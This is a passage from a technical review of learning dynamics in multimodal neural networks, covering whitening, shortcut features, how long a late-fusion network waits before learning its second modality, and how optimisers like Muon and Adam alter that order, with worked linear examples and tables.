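In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied this drawback for networks with a single kind of input. A linear model trained with ordinary gradient descent first learns the directions in which the data vary most. If those directions contain the signal and the rest contain noise, stopping training early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the model fits signal and noise at the same rate.

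They trained fully connected networks on small images of handwritten digits and of everyday objects. When there were fewer examples than input dimensions and the whitening was computed from training and test images together, the networks did no better than chance on new images. When it was computed from the training images alone, the networks could still generalise, but less well than without whitening. On the object images, a gap of 20 per cent remained even with about ten times as many examples as input dimensions. Whitening reduced the number of passes through the data needed for training by as much as a hundredfold, and the theory predicts that it does little harm when examples vastly outnumber dimensions. It would therefore be safe in the running example, which has two readings and thousands of examples.

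Partial whitening may be a reasonable compromise. Wadia and colleagues blended ordinary gradient descent with an optimiser that has much the same effect as whitening. An intermediate blend trained faster than gradient descent and had a lower loss on new images. Judging by the formulas, a gentler correction for multimodal data would be to multiply each modality by a single number, chosen so that the modality's ‖Σ_yx‖ equals the square root of its predictive value alone. For the 16 copies that number is 1/4. The network would then learn the better predictor first, and the scaling would not magnify the noise directions within a modality, though one would still need enough data to estimate the predictive value.

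Whitening equalises the variance of the raw inputs, but a network with deep nonlinear branches may need several layers to extract the useful feature from one modality and only one layer for the other. Neither Σ_A nor Σ_yxA reflects this difference.

### Availability against predictivity in nonlinear networks

The clearest experiments on this in nonlinear networks concern features within one modality. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

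The researchers generated data with two classes and two hidden features. The sign of the "core" feature matched the class 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the "shortcut" feature matched it no more often than that. They multiplied each feature by its own amplification factor, spread it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input and added the results. Amplification represents both larger values and more copies, the two effects described above that raise ‖Σ_yx‖. Each training set had 3,200 examples, and the standard network had eight layers with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

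To measure bias, they tested each trained network on 900 points spread evenly over the two features. They calculated how much more its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same figure for a statistically optimal classifier. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a network that weighs the features correctly.

When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, the networks favoured whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased when trained on the same data, in which the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature.

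The results were similar with pictures. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and the size of each shape determined its availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied too much on the circle when it had four times the area of the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive.

In another experiment, they gave both features the same amplification but passed the core feature through a stack of random nonlinear layers before it reached the network, and the shortcut through only a single nonlinear step. The networks preferred the shortcut despite the equal scale, which is good evidence that whitening the inputs would not be enough to remove the bias when branches are deep.

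Hermann and colleagues found little bias in networks without nonlinear units, and a proof for very wide two-layer networks shows none in the linear case. This seems to contradict the multimodal theory, but Hermann and colleagues measured what networks rely on after training, whereas the superficial preference of a linear late-fusion network affects only the order of learning. In the nonlinear networks, the effect of scale remained at the end of training.

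According to the approximate proof for ReLU networks, the network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and average value within its class. If the classes are coded as +1 and −1, that product is the feature's input-output correlation. The same quantity therefore determines the order of learning in the linear theory and reliance in a wide ReLU network. The proof relies on a simplified formula for the network and on small variation within each class, so this parallel is encouraging but not conclusive.

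Availability is harder to set by hand in natural images. Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and kept the bird 99 per cent predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or turning it grey all raised accuracy on those pictures.

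*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) estimates availability on such images using the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. A labelling of the images is highly available if it lines up with the patterns in this table that the network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, the labels that a pretrained ResNet-18 had in effect learned were more available than the correct labels, and less predictive. The researchers chose those labels by inspecting the network's answers, so the close match with its answers proves nothing, but the higher availability is a real finding. In a controlled test with handwritten digits, a patch in the corner became more available as it grew from one pixel to seven by seven.

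Their theory also covers networks that the small-weight calculation leaves out. In a very wide network, the table can stay nearly constant during training, and learning speed then depends on the variance of the inputs but not on their correlation with the target. In the running example, the speeds would be 4 for A and 1 for B, compared with 4 and 3 when the weights start small. Scale would therefore matter even more here, and whitening would let the network learn both readings at the same rate.

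In all these experiments, the features pass through the same layers of one network, so the setup is closer to early fusion than to two separate branches. The experiments support the claim that scale and redundancy can outweigh predictive value, but they don't test the growth-rate formula on images and sound.

The amount of training data may also matter, although t_A depends on the data only through an average. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the errors it leaves. A complex feature takes longer to describe but predicts better, so it shortens the combined description only when there are enough examples for the savings on errors to exceed the added length. Their theory predicts that networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grow,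 and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence. A network may therefore neglect a modality when trained on a small pilot dataset but use it when trained on the full one.

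## Calculating how long the second modality waits

While a late-fusion network is learning modality A, the weights for modality B also grow, but more slowly. The delay before the network learns B depends on how large B's weights are when the network learns A and how fast they grow afterwards. Zhang, Latham and Saxe calculated both for two-layer linear networks with small starting weights.

### Two stages of growth

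In the first stage each branch grows at a rate equal to its own input-output correlation. A's weights reach a size near 1 at t_A = τ‖Σ_yxA‖⁻¹ ln(1/u0). By then B's weights have grown from u0 to about

u_B(t_A) = u0^(1 − ‖Σ_yxB‖/‖Σ_yxA‖)

The second stage begins when A's multiplier settles at its least-squares value, Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹. B's weights now grow at a new rate:

residual rate = ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

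Σ_yxB is B's whole correlation with the target, and the term subtracted from it is the part that A already accounts for. B's weights must grow from u_B(t_A) to a size near 1 at this rate, so

t_B − t_A = τ(1 − ‖Σ_yxB‖/‖Σ_yxA‖) ln(1/u0) / residual rate

Adding t_A and dividing by it gives the time ratio:

t_B/t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yxA‖ − ‖Σ_yxB‖) / ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

The 1 stands for the time the network spends learning A. The numerator of the fraction is the gap between the two growth rates in the first stage, which determines how far B falls behind. The denominator is the speed at which B then catches up. The learning rate and the size of the starting weights cancel, so the ratio depends only on the data. The wait itself still gets longer if either is smaller.

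If the modalities are uncorrelated, Σ_AB is zero and the ratio reduces to ‖Σ_yxA‖/‖Σ_yxB‖. In the running example, y = x_A + 3x_B and the modalities' correlations with y are 4 and 3, so the ratio is 4/3.

When B has many components, its first-layer weights may have to change direction at the start of the second stage, because the components that best predict the target may not be the ones that best predict the remaining error. This change takes little time because B's output weights have already grown and drive the first-layer weights in the new direction. Even if the new direction is at right angles to the old one, the delay is only about ln 2 divided by the residual rate, in units of τ, no matter how small the starting weights are.

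The wait disappears when the correlations are equal. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang and colleagues found the same for fully connected linear networks learning three patterns. The plateaus shortened as the patterns' strengths moved closer together, and when all three were equal, only the initial plateau remained. Adding hidden units hardly changed the loss curves, so a wider linear network probably wouldn't shorten B's wait.

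### The example with correlated inputs

Now let x_A and x_B have a correlation of 0.5, with the same target and the same standard deviations of 2 and 1. Their average product, Σ_AB, is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Each modality's input-output correlation now includes some of the other's effect:

Σ_yxA = 4 + 3 × 1 = 7

Σ_yxB = 1 + 3 = 4

After learning A, the network multiplies x_A by 7/4 = 1.75. The residual rate is 4 − 1.75 × 1 = 2.25, and the time ratio is 1 + (7 − 4)/2.25 = 7/3.

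When each modality is a single reading, the residual rate simplifies to w_B σ_B²(1 − ρ²), where w_B is B's final multiplier, σ_B is B's standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between A and B. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of B's variance that A cannot reproduce. The table shows how the example changes with ρ.

| Correlation between inputs | Input-output correlations of A and B | Residual rate | Time ratio | A's multiplier in the unimodal phase | Squared error left in the unimodal phase |
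|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.8 and 2.6 | 2.88 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 8.64 of 10.6 |
| 0 | 4 and 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 9 of 13 |
| 0.5 | 7 and 4 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.75 | 6.75 of 19 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 and 4.8 | 0.57 | 9.07 | 2.35 | 1.71 of 23.8 |
| 1 | 10 and 5 | 0 | infinite | 2.50 | 0 of 25 |

A higher ratio doesn't always mean that the network learns B later. With u0 = 0.01, the formula gives a t_B of 1.54τ both for uncorrelated inputs and for a correlation of 0.5, though the exact match is a coincidence of these numbers. The ratio rises from 4/3 to 7/3 only because t_A falls from 1.15τ to 0.66τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps, so with the correlated inputs the network would learn A after about 660 steps and B after about 1,540. If someone stopped training shortly after the first drop in the loss, the network wouldn't have learned B in either case, but the correlated inputs leave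 more time to make that mistake.

### Crediting A with part of B's effect

In the correlated example, A's multiplier settles at 1.75, although x_A's own effect on the target is 1. When x_A rises by one unit, x_B rises by Σ_AB/Σ_A = 0.25 on average, which raises the target by a further 0.75. While B's weights are still near zero, A's multiplier includes that 0.75. This mis-attribution is called omitted-variable bias in ordinary regression.

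Mis-attribution is temporary in this network. As B's multiplier grows towards 3, the error that A was compensating for disappears, and A's multiplier falls back from 1.75 to 1. During the unimodal phase, however, the inflated multiplier is the best one for that data, leaving an error of 6.75 compared with 9 for a multiplier of 1.

The multiplier for A learned in the unimodal phase stops being the best one if the inputs lose their correlation. Suppose training ends in that phase, and the network then receives data in which x_A and x_B are uncorrelated. Its squared error is 0.75² × 4 + 9 = 11.25, where 9 comes from leaving out B and 2.25 from the credit wrongly given to A. A network with the correct multiplier for A and nothing for B would have an error of 9.

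When the correlation is negative, A's multiplier undershoots at first. At −0.2, x_B tends to fall when x_A rises, which offsets some of A's effect. A's multiplier therefore settles at 0.7, then rises to 1 once the network learns B.

A stronger negative correlation can change the order of learning. At −0.25, the two input-output correlations are both 2.5. At −0.5, they are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the network learns B first. The formula then applies with A and B exchanged, and the multiplier is 2 instead of 3. Learning B raises A's growth rate from 1 to 3, because the network has accounted for part of the effect that was masking A's contribution.

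Near −1, the first modality can be learned with the wrong sign. At −0.9, A's input-output correlation is −1.4 and B's is 1.2, so A is again learned first, but with a multiplier of −0.35. A's weights later have to shrink almost to zero and grow again before the multiplier can reach 1, and the two-stage formula leaves out this extra stage.

### When one modality duplicates the other

At a correlation of 1, x_A is always twice x_B, and the target equals both 2.5x_A and 5x_B. Once the network has learned A, there is no error left, so the residual rate is zero and the network never learns B. With starting weights of 0.01, the gradient equations give final multipliers of about 2.49 for A and 0.016 for B. B's small multiplier comes from the first stage, while the network is learning A.

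The network uses x_A because x_A has the larger scale. If the copies had the same scale, their weights would grow together, each would end up with half of the effect, and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

Any pair of multipliers with 2w_A + w_B = 5 fits this data perfectly, so ignoring B doesn't reduce accuracy on similar data. Ignoring B would also be justified under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, since using a second copy makes a rule longer to describe without reducing its errors. They also identify cases in which limiting the training data helps, because it keeps a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere, and a network can't be misled by an input it never learns to use.

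Ignoring B is a problem if B was installed as a backup, as second sensors often are. If sensor A fails and reads zero, the network with multipliers of 2.49 and 0.016 has a squared error of 24.8 out of 25. A network with multipliers of 1 and 3 would have an error of only 4 after the same failure, but both networks fit the training data equally well, so gradient descent does not favour the second. If B is meant as a backup, the training data has to include examples in which A is missing or wrong.

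Real inputs are seldom exact duplicates. Two microphones recording the same voice each pick up their own noise, and a network can reduce that noise by averaging the two recordings. B then adds information, so the wait is finite, though it may be long. At a correlation of 0.9 in the example, the network takes about nine times as long to learn B as to learn A, and learning B removes the last 1.71 of an error that began at 23.8. Many people would reasonably stop training before the network learns B.

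But a long wait doesn't show that a modality is redundant. If the inputs are uncorrelated again and x_B is recorded in units ten times as large, its standard deviation is 0.1 and its multiplier has to be 30. Its input-output correlation falls from 3 to 0.3, and the time ratio rises from 1.33 to 13.3, but B would still remove 9 of the original 13. We can distinguish a redundant modality from one recorded on a small scale by fitting one least-squares model to A alone and another to both modalities. The difference between their errors is how much learning B will reduce the network's error, at least in this linear setting.

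### How well the formula matches simulations

Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that the formula closely matched the time ratios in simulations of two-layer late-fusion linear networks. It also matched the ratios in ReLU networks trained on a linear target, although these took about twice as long to train.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very small starting weights. It leaves out the time that A's multiplier takes to settle and the fact that B's must grow to 3, past 1. These omissions matter less as the weights start smaller, but the improvement is slow, since both times grow only with the logarithm of 1/u0. Solving the gradient equations for the running example, and taking t_B as the time when B reaches half its final multiplier, gives these ratios:

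| Correlation between inputs | Formula | Starting weights of 0.01 | Starting weights of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | about 2.5 | about 2.4 |

The formula is too low in all four cases, so here it would be safer to train for somewhat longer than it suggests.

A proof in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) explains the agreement of the ReLU networks. It shows that some two-layer ReLU networks learn exactly as linear ones do, but at half the speed. The networks must be "bias-free", which here means that their units have no added constant. The data must be symmetric, so that every input is as common as its negative and negating an input negates the target. Gaussian inputs with mean zero and a linear target meet both symmetry conditions.

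A ReLU unit responds to only half of such a dataset. Because of the symmetry, the average products of inputs and targets are the same in that half as in the whole, so the unit's gradient is half that of a linear unit. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number α instead of zero, learns at (1 + α)/2 times the speed of a linear unit.

The proof is for a fully connected network and assumes that the starting weights of the two layers are already aligned. In a simulation with small random starting weights, which break the alignment assumption, the weights stayed within 0.3 per cent of the prediction. The symmetry argument also applies separately to each branch of a late-fusion network. Halving the speed doubles both t_A and t_B, so their ratio stays the same.

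This makes the ReLU result weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues also proved that these two-layer networks can express a function that changes sign with its input only if the function is linear. On a linear target with symmetric data, the ReLU network behaves as a linear network throughout training, so its agreement with the formula can't show what would happen on a task that needs the nonlinearity.

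## Checking whether the calculation holds for nonlinear networks and other optimisers

The formulas for the order of learning and the wait assume linear branches, small starting weights and plain gradient descent. In the nonlinear late-fusion classifier that Huang and colleagues analysed, however, the random starting weights helped determine which modality the network learned, and the training error often reached zero before the network had learned the other.

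### A classifier with two inputs for every class

In their data, each example belongs to one of K classes and comes in two modalities. Within a modality, each class has its own direction in the input, called its feature, and these directions are at right angles to each other. An input is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise (sparse coding). An input from class 7 usually contains feature 7 with a coefficient of at least 1, along with weaker traces of other classes' features. The paper calls such an input "sufficient".

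The input is "insufficient" with a small probability μ, which can differ between the modalities. In an insufficient input, the right class's feature is so faint that traces of other classes can obscure it.

Each branch has one hidden layer, with a separate group of m hidden units for every class. The score for a class is the sum of the outputs of its units in both branches. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weights on the cross-entropy loss, and the output weights stay fixed at 1.

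The hidden units use a smoothed ReLU. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, but the smoothed version has a slope of 1 only above a threshold β. Between 0 and β its output is x^q/(qβ^(q−1)), where q is at least 3, so its slope is (x/β)^(q−1). If q is 3 and a unit's input is 1 per cent of the threshold, the slope is only 0.0001.

### Why a small lead becomes decisive

For one class and one branch, let Γ be the response of the best-aligned hidden unit to that class's feature. Early in training it grows roughly as

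dΓ/dt = S Γ^(q−1)

where S measures the strength of the feature in the training examples. With q = 3, doubling Γ makes it grow four times as fast, so a unit that starts slightly ahead pulls away.

Suppose S is 1 for both modalities and Γ starts at 0.0011 in one branch and 0.0010 in the other. By the time the larger Γ reaches 1, the smaller has reached only 0.011. In a two-layer linear branch, Γ grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the larger would stay 10 per cent ahead and the smaller would be at 0.91.

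The tensor power method behaves the same way. It finds one component of a multi-way table of numbers by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the table. Each repetition raises the ratios between the components to a power, so the component that starts slightly ahead soon dominates.

Solving the growth equation shows that the winner is the modality with the larger value of

Γ(0) S^(1/(q−2))

so the data still matter. S depends on the q-th power of the feature's coefficient. With q = 3, doubling the coefficients in modality A multiplies its S by eight, and modality B can win a class only if its best unit starts more than eight times as well aligned. Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker modality keeps some chance of winning, and that this chance shrinks no faster than a power of 1/m.

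Once the units for the modality learned first pass the threshold, the loss begins to fall. The other modality's units stay on the flat part of the smoothed ReLU, close to their starting size, until training has nearly finished.

This result depends heavily on the smoothing, because the branches compete at inputs near zero, where the smoothed function differs most from the ReLU. With an ordinary ReLU and the same fixed output weights, the active units in both branches would start learning at full speed, and a small lead would stay small. The paper justifies using the smoothed function in place of the ReLU on the grounds that both are linear for large inputs and the smoothed one has a continuous gradient.

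### What the theorems say about errors

A network trained on one modality reaches zero training error. Its test error is close to μ, the share of insufficient examples, which is about the lowest error achievable with that modality.

The jointly trained network also reaches zero training error, even on the insufficient examples, presumably by fitting their noise. But each modality has a non-negligible probability of ending up with a poor branch, one whose test error is at least 1/K when used alone.

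The paper mistakenly describes an error of 1/K as "almost random guessing". With ten classes, random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, but 1/K is only 10 per cent. A branch would have an error of 1/K if it missed one class completely and got all the others right. The theorem gives a lower bound, so the branch's error may be much higher.

The joint network's test error is approximately

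p_A μ_A + p_B μ_B

where p_A is the probability that modality A wins a class, averaged over classes, and p_B is about 1 − p_A. Suppose 2 per cent of examples are insufficient in A and 10 per cent in B, and A wins 70 per cent of classes. The joint error is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per cent. A network trained on A alone would have an error of 2 per cent. If examples became insufficient independently in the two modalities, a network that had learned both could get down to around 0.2 per cent, because only one example in 500 would be insufficient in both.

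The theorems hold only when K is large enough. In the version in the paper's main text, the right feature in an insufficient example has a coefficient of about K^(−0.05), while the traces of other features have a size of one over a power of ln K. If that power and all the constants are 1, K has to exceed about 10³⁹ before the traces are stronger than the right feature. The proof also covers other settings, but its error rates are not predictions for a real classifier.

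Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify items from a picture and a text, then tested the image and text branches separately. The image branch scored zero on classes such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained only on images had some success with them. This is consistent with the modalities competing over each class and one of them winning. It doesn't show that chance determined which one won, because the text may have carried a stronger signal for those classes.

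### Where the two accounts differ

| | Two-layer linear branches | Huang and colleagues' network | Assumption behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the winner | Input-output correlations, if the branches start at similar sizes | Signal strength and the random start together | Growth proportional to a branch's size, or to a higher power of it |
| How far a win extends | The whole output | One class | A single numerical output, or separate hidden units for each class |
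| What happens to the loser | Learned later, unless it is redundant | Still near its starting size when training has nearly finished | How much error the winner leaves for the loser to remove |

The last row conflicts with the linear theory less than it seems to, because the theory also predicts a very long wait before a network learns a near-duplicate of the modality it learned first. In Huang and colleagues' data, either modality alone classifies nearly every example correctly, so each is almost a duplicate of the other for predicting the label. In the running example with uncorrelated inputs, by contrast, only B can remove the error that remains after the network learns A.

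A linear network with several outputs could also learn a different modality first for each output, so the real gap in the linear theory is that it leaves out chance.

In their 2026 paper on simplicity bias across architectures, Zhang and colleagues explain when chance matters. They classify two-layer networks by how a hidden unit's output depends on its first-layer weights. If the output is proportional to those weights, as in a linear network, the data determine what the network learns first. If it depends on their square, growth favours units that are already large, so the unit with the largest starting weights grows while the others stay small. They prove this for linear and quadratic units and conjecture that the effect is at least as strong for higher powers. Huang and colleagues' units behave like the quadratic ones because their growth speed depends on at least the square of their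 size.

Linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in transformers, is quadratic in this sense, so it learns one attention head at a time. When all the heads receive every input, which one learns first may not matter much, because any of them can learn the strongest pattern. But in a late-fusion network, each unit receives only its own branch's modality, so the unit that starts ahead also determines which modality the network learns first.

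Depth has a similar effect even in linear networks. If all the layers of a branch start at the same small size u0, a three-layer branch grows at a speed proportional to u², and its learning time is about τ/(‖Σ_yx‖u0), so the starting size matters as much as the correlation. In the running example, where the correlations are 4 and 3, B would be learned first if its weights started just over a third larger than A's. With four layers, 16 per cent larger would be enough. With two layers, B would have to start about three times as large if A started at 0.01. Random differences largely average out in wide layers, but two encoders with different initialisation schemes could easily differ by 16 per cent.

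### The first stage in deep nonlinear networks

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) comes closest to confirming the linear formula for t_A. It covers fully connected networks of any depth with one numerical output, trained on squared error. The activation function must be smooth, pass through the origin and have a positive slope there, as tanh, GELU and SiLU do.

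Such a function is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with tiny weights behaves almost like a linear one. The hard part is proving that the small deviations don't add up during a long plateau. In linear networks, the balance u² − v² between layers stays constant, and Rawal and DeWeese show that a nonlinear network's departure from this rule stays negligible until the first escape.

They let the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at an ordinary scale. The time to leave the first saddle is then proportional to

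- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)) for r of 3 or more

Here Γ is the length of the average product of input and target, which is ‖Σ_yx‖ in the linear theory. The result for r = 2 has the same form as t_A. The power of ε depends only on the number of small layers. Width, total depth and activation affect the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify.

Tests of the formula used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with both artificial targets and real class labels. With the constant fixed on one of the digit conditions, the predicted times closely matched the observed ones on both sets of images. The match also held with stochastic gradient descent.

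These networks have no separate branches, but the result should still apply to each branch of a late-fusion network separately. Before anything has been learned, the branches barely interact, because the remaining error is nearly the whole target for both. If both have the same architecture and starting scale, the branch with the larger correlation should therefore escape first.

The formula needs a correlation above zero, but a modality can determine the target completely and still have no correlation with it. For example, if y = x² and x is as often positive as negative, the average product of x and y is zero. The same would be true of a temperature sensor if both heat and cold were dangerous. In such cases, the theory doesn't predict when the network will learn the modality. The contributions of different features can also cancel. When the researchers rotated two equally strong features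 of the target so that their contributions increasingly opposed each other, the escape slowed as predicted.

ReLU networks need separate treatment because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the directions in which the weights of a deep ReLU network can grow away from zero. In the fastest direction, the later layers are nearly "rank-one", meaning all the units in a layer respond to almost the same combination of inputs. The earlier layers can be more complicated.

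Their counterexample also shows how the correlation formula can fail. Its eight points are evenly spaced around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. A three-layer ReLU network can leave zero at a speed of 0.5 if its first layer is rank-two, compared with 0.414 if every layer is rank-one. Wider networks found the faster direction more often. The input-output correlation in this dataset is zero, so the linear formula would predict that the network never leaves zero. The data also break the symmetry condition under which bias-free ReLU networks learn like linear ones, because opposite points have the same target instead of opposite targets.

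### Later stages are less certain

Both theories cover only the first escape, so they support the prediction of which modality the network learns first, but not the formula for the delay before it learns the second.

For two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues identify sets of weights that training cannot leave. For example, a hidden unit whose weights are all zero stays that way, and two units with equal weights stay equal. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. Training that starts near the set tends to follow it to the narrower network's best solution, which is often a saddle of the wide network. Each stage then adds one or a few units. In a ReLU network, a new unit adds a kink to the network's function, and in an attention model, the new unit is another head.

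Networks can learn in stages even when their starting weights aren't small. In simulations of linear networks that started with large but low-rank weights, the loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off and dropped in steps. A late-fusion network with one pretrained branch and one new branch with weights near zero would start close to a similar set of weights, so it could also pause before learning the new modality.

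Large random starting weights remove the stages, as they do in linear networks, and tanh units can remove them too. A tanh network's weights become nearly rank-one at first, but as they grow, tanh stops being approximately linear and training does not keep the weights rank-one, so no mechanism brings the network to the next saddle. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, although the stationary points exist at any depth. Bantzis and colleagues saw two saddles when they trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits, but it remains a conjecture that deep ReLU networks keep moving from saddle to saddle.

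Late fusion should be more robust to this problem than a single tanh network. The A-only stationary point still exists if B's units output zero for a zero input. Near that point, a two-layer branch B with a smooth activation grows at a rate proportional to the average product of x_B and the error A leaves. In a linear network, this is the residual rate from the time-ratio formula. In a nonlinear network, one can measure it by training on A alone, saving the errors and correlating them with B's inputs. The estimate will be rough if branch A is still improving, because the error is still changing.

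### Gradient noise slows the stages

Gradient noise lengthens the stages in deep linear networks but keeps their order, and a formula from Corlouer and colleagues helps to explain why it gives no head start. For a pattern of strength s that the network has learned up to w, the variance of the noise is proportional to

(learning rate / batch size) × (s − w)² × w^(4(L−1)/L)

where L is the number of layers. This vanishes when w is zero. In the two-input example, the tiny weights that slow B's learning also shrink its gradient noise.

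The noise also vanishes when w reaches s. It is greatest when a two-layer network has learned half of a pattern, or when a four-layer network has learned 60 per cent. In the four-layer experiments, the noise peaked just before each pattern was fully learned. If one branch's gradients suddenly vary more between batches, the network might therefore be in the middle of learning that modality. The formula assumes whitened inputs, a fresh batch at every step and no noise in the labels. With noisy labels, the gradients keep fluctuating after a pattern has been learned.

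### Muon and Adam change the order itself

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that several developers have used to train language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It sets all the singular values of each update matrix to about 1, so the weights move equally far in every direction that has a gradient.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study a simplified version of Muon without momentum. With it, a two-layer linear network learns all patterns at the same speed from the start and avoids the saddles. Weaker patterns have less far to go, so they finish first. The time each pattern takes is proportional to the square root of its strength.

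In the two-input example, this removes the plateau from the unimodal phase. With one hidden unit in each branch, every weight matrix is a single number, and equalising its update leaves only the sign. All four weights then grow at the same constant speed, and each multiplier grows as t². A's multiplier reaches 1 at t = 1 and B's reaches 3 at t = 1.73. The network is therefore already a third of the way through learning B when it finishes learning A, and starting the weights closer to zero would not create a plateau.

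But simplified Muon still doesn't learn the better predictor first. In the rescaled example, 2x_A + 3x_B, gradient descent learns B first, but simplified Muon finishes learning A first because A's multiplier only has to reach 2, while B's has to reach 3. Standardising the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee the better order with this optimiser, although the order matters less when both multipliers grow together.

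Muon can also change what the trained network relies on. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. With stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for much longer, and shape was still the stronger influence at the end. With Muon, the network started using the pixel earlier, and the pixel became the stronger influence. With a brighter pixel, the network trained by gradient descent favoured the pixel instead, and the one trained by Muon did better on digits without it. Learning everything at once helps when the most available feature is misleading, but hurts when gradient descent would have learned the misleading feature later.

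Another of their experiments uses a toy multimodal model. Seven input sources and seven output sources each have their own linear layer, and all of them share a hidden layer. The task is the same for all 49 input-output pairs, but the training data include only 14 of them. After training with stochastic gradient descent, the network also solved the unseen pairs. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training data just as well but failed on the unseen pairs, because it had memorised each training pair separately. Equal learning speeds may therefore keep a network from learning structure that the modalities could share. These experiments are small, and the researchers note that training large models with plain gradient descent is currently too unstable for a direct comparison.

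There is less evidence on Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a consistently tiny gradient still moves about as fast as any other. In the two-input example, this is nearly the same as keeping only the gradient's sign. With a learning rate of 0.001 and starting weights of 0.01, A's multiplier would reach 1 after about 1,000 steps and B's would reach 3 after about 1,700, again without a plateau. This calculation follows from the update rule, but it has not been proved for real multimodal networks. In larger networks Adam and Muon differ, because Adam rescales individual weights while Muon rescales whole directions. In the digit experiment, stochastic gradient descent could outperform both Adam and Muon on images without a helpful pixel.

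Changing the optimiser does not always stop a network from relying on a single feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. Accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled but stayed perfect when the complex ones were. The paper reports the same extreme reliance across several architectures and optimisers.

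### When to trust the linear prediction

The linear formulas are a reasonable guide to which modality a late-fusion network will learn first if these conditions hold:

- **Correlation:** Every important modality has an input-output correlation clearly above zero. For a classifier, calculate it separately for each class, since the order may differ between them.
- **Activation:** The hidden units are roughly linear near zero, or they are ReLUs and the data are nearly symmetric.
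- **Starting weights:** Both branches start small, at the same scale and with the same depth. If they have three or more layers, the gap between the correlations should be larger than any difference in starting scale.
- **Optimiser:** Training uses gradient descent, with or without random batches. Don't apply the time ratio to Adam or Muon.
- **Repeatability:** The same modality comes first in several short runs from different random starts. If the winner changes, the starting weights are affecting the result.

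The formula also needs a target that is close to linear to predict how long the delay is before the network learns the second modality. If the target is far from linear, it is better to measure how strongly the second modality correlates with the errors of a network trained on the first.

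## Choosing where in the network to combine the modalities

In a late-fusion network, growth in one branch's weights doesn't increase the other's. If the network combines the modalities earlier, they share the layers after the fusion point. The weights in those layers grow while the network learns modality A, which then strengthens the gradient that passes through them to the weights for modality B.

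### How shared layers help the second modality

Take a three-layer network with one unit in each layer, trained on the running example, y = x_A + 3x_B. If it combines the modalities at the second layer, its prediction is

prediction = v(a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B)

and B's first weight follows

τ db₁/dt = v b₂ E_B

With late fusion, B has its own third weight, b₃, which replaces v in this equation. Suppose the network has just learned A, B's weights are all still 0.01, and E_B is 3. The shared weight v has already grown to about 1, so b₁ changes at a speed of 0.03, in units of 1/τ. With late fusion, the speed is 0.0003 because b₃ is still 0.01.

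The network still pauses at the A-only saddle, because b₂ is small, but the pause gets shorter with each layer that the modalities share.

### The time ratio in deep networks

Let L be the total number of layers and L_f the layer at which the modalities combine. For small starting weights u0 and L_f above 2, *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* gives the two times as

t_A = τ u0^(2 − L) I / ‖Σ_yxA‖

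t_B − t_A = τ(1 − k) u0^(2 − L_f) / [(L_f − 2) × S × residual rate]

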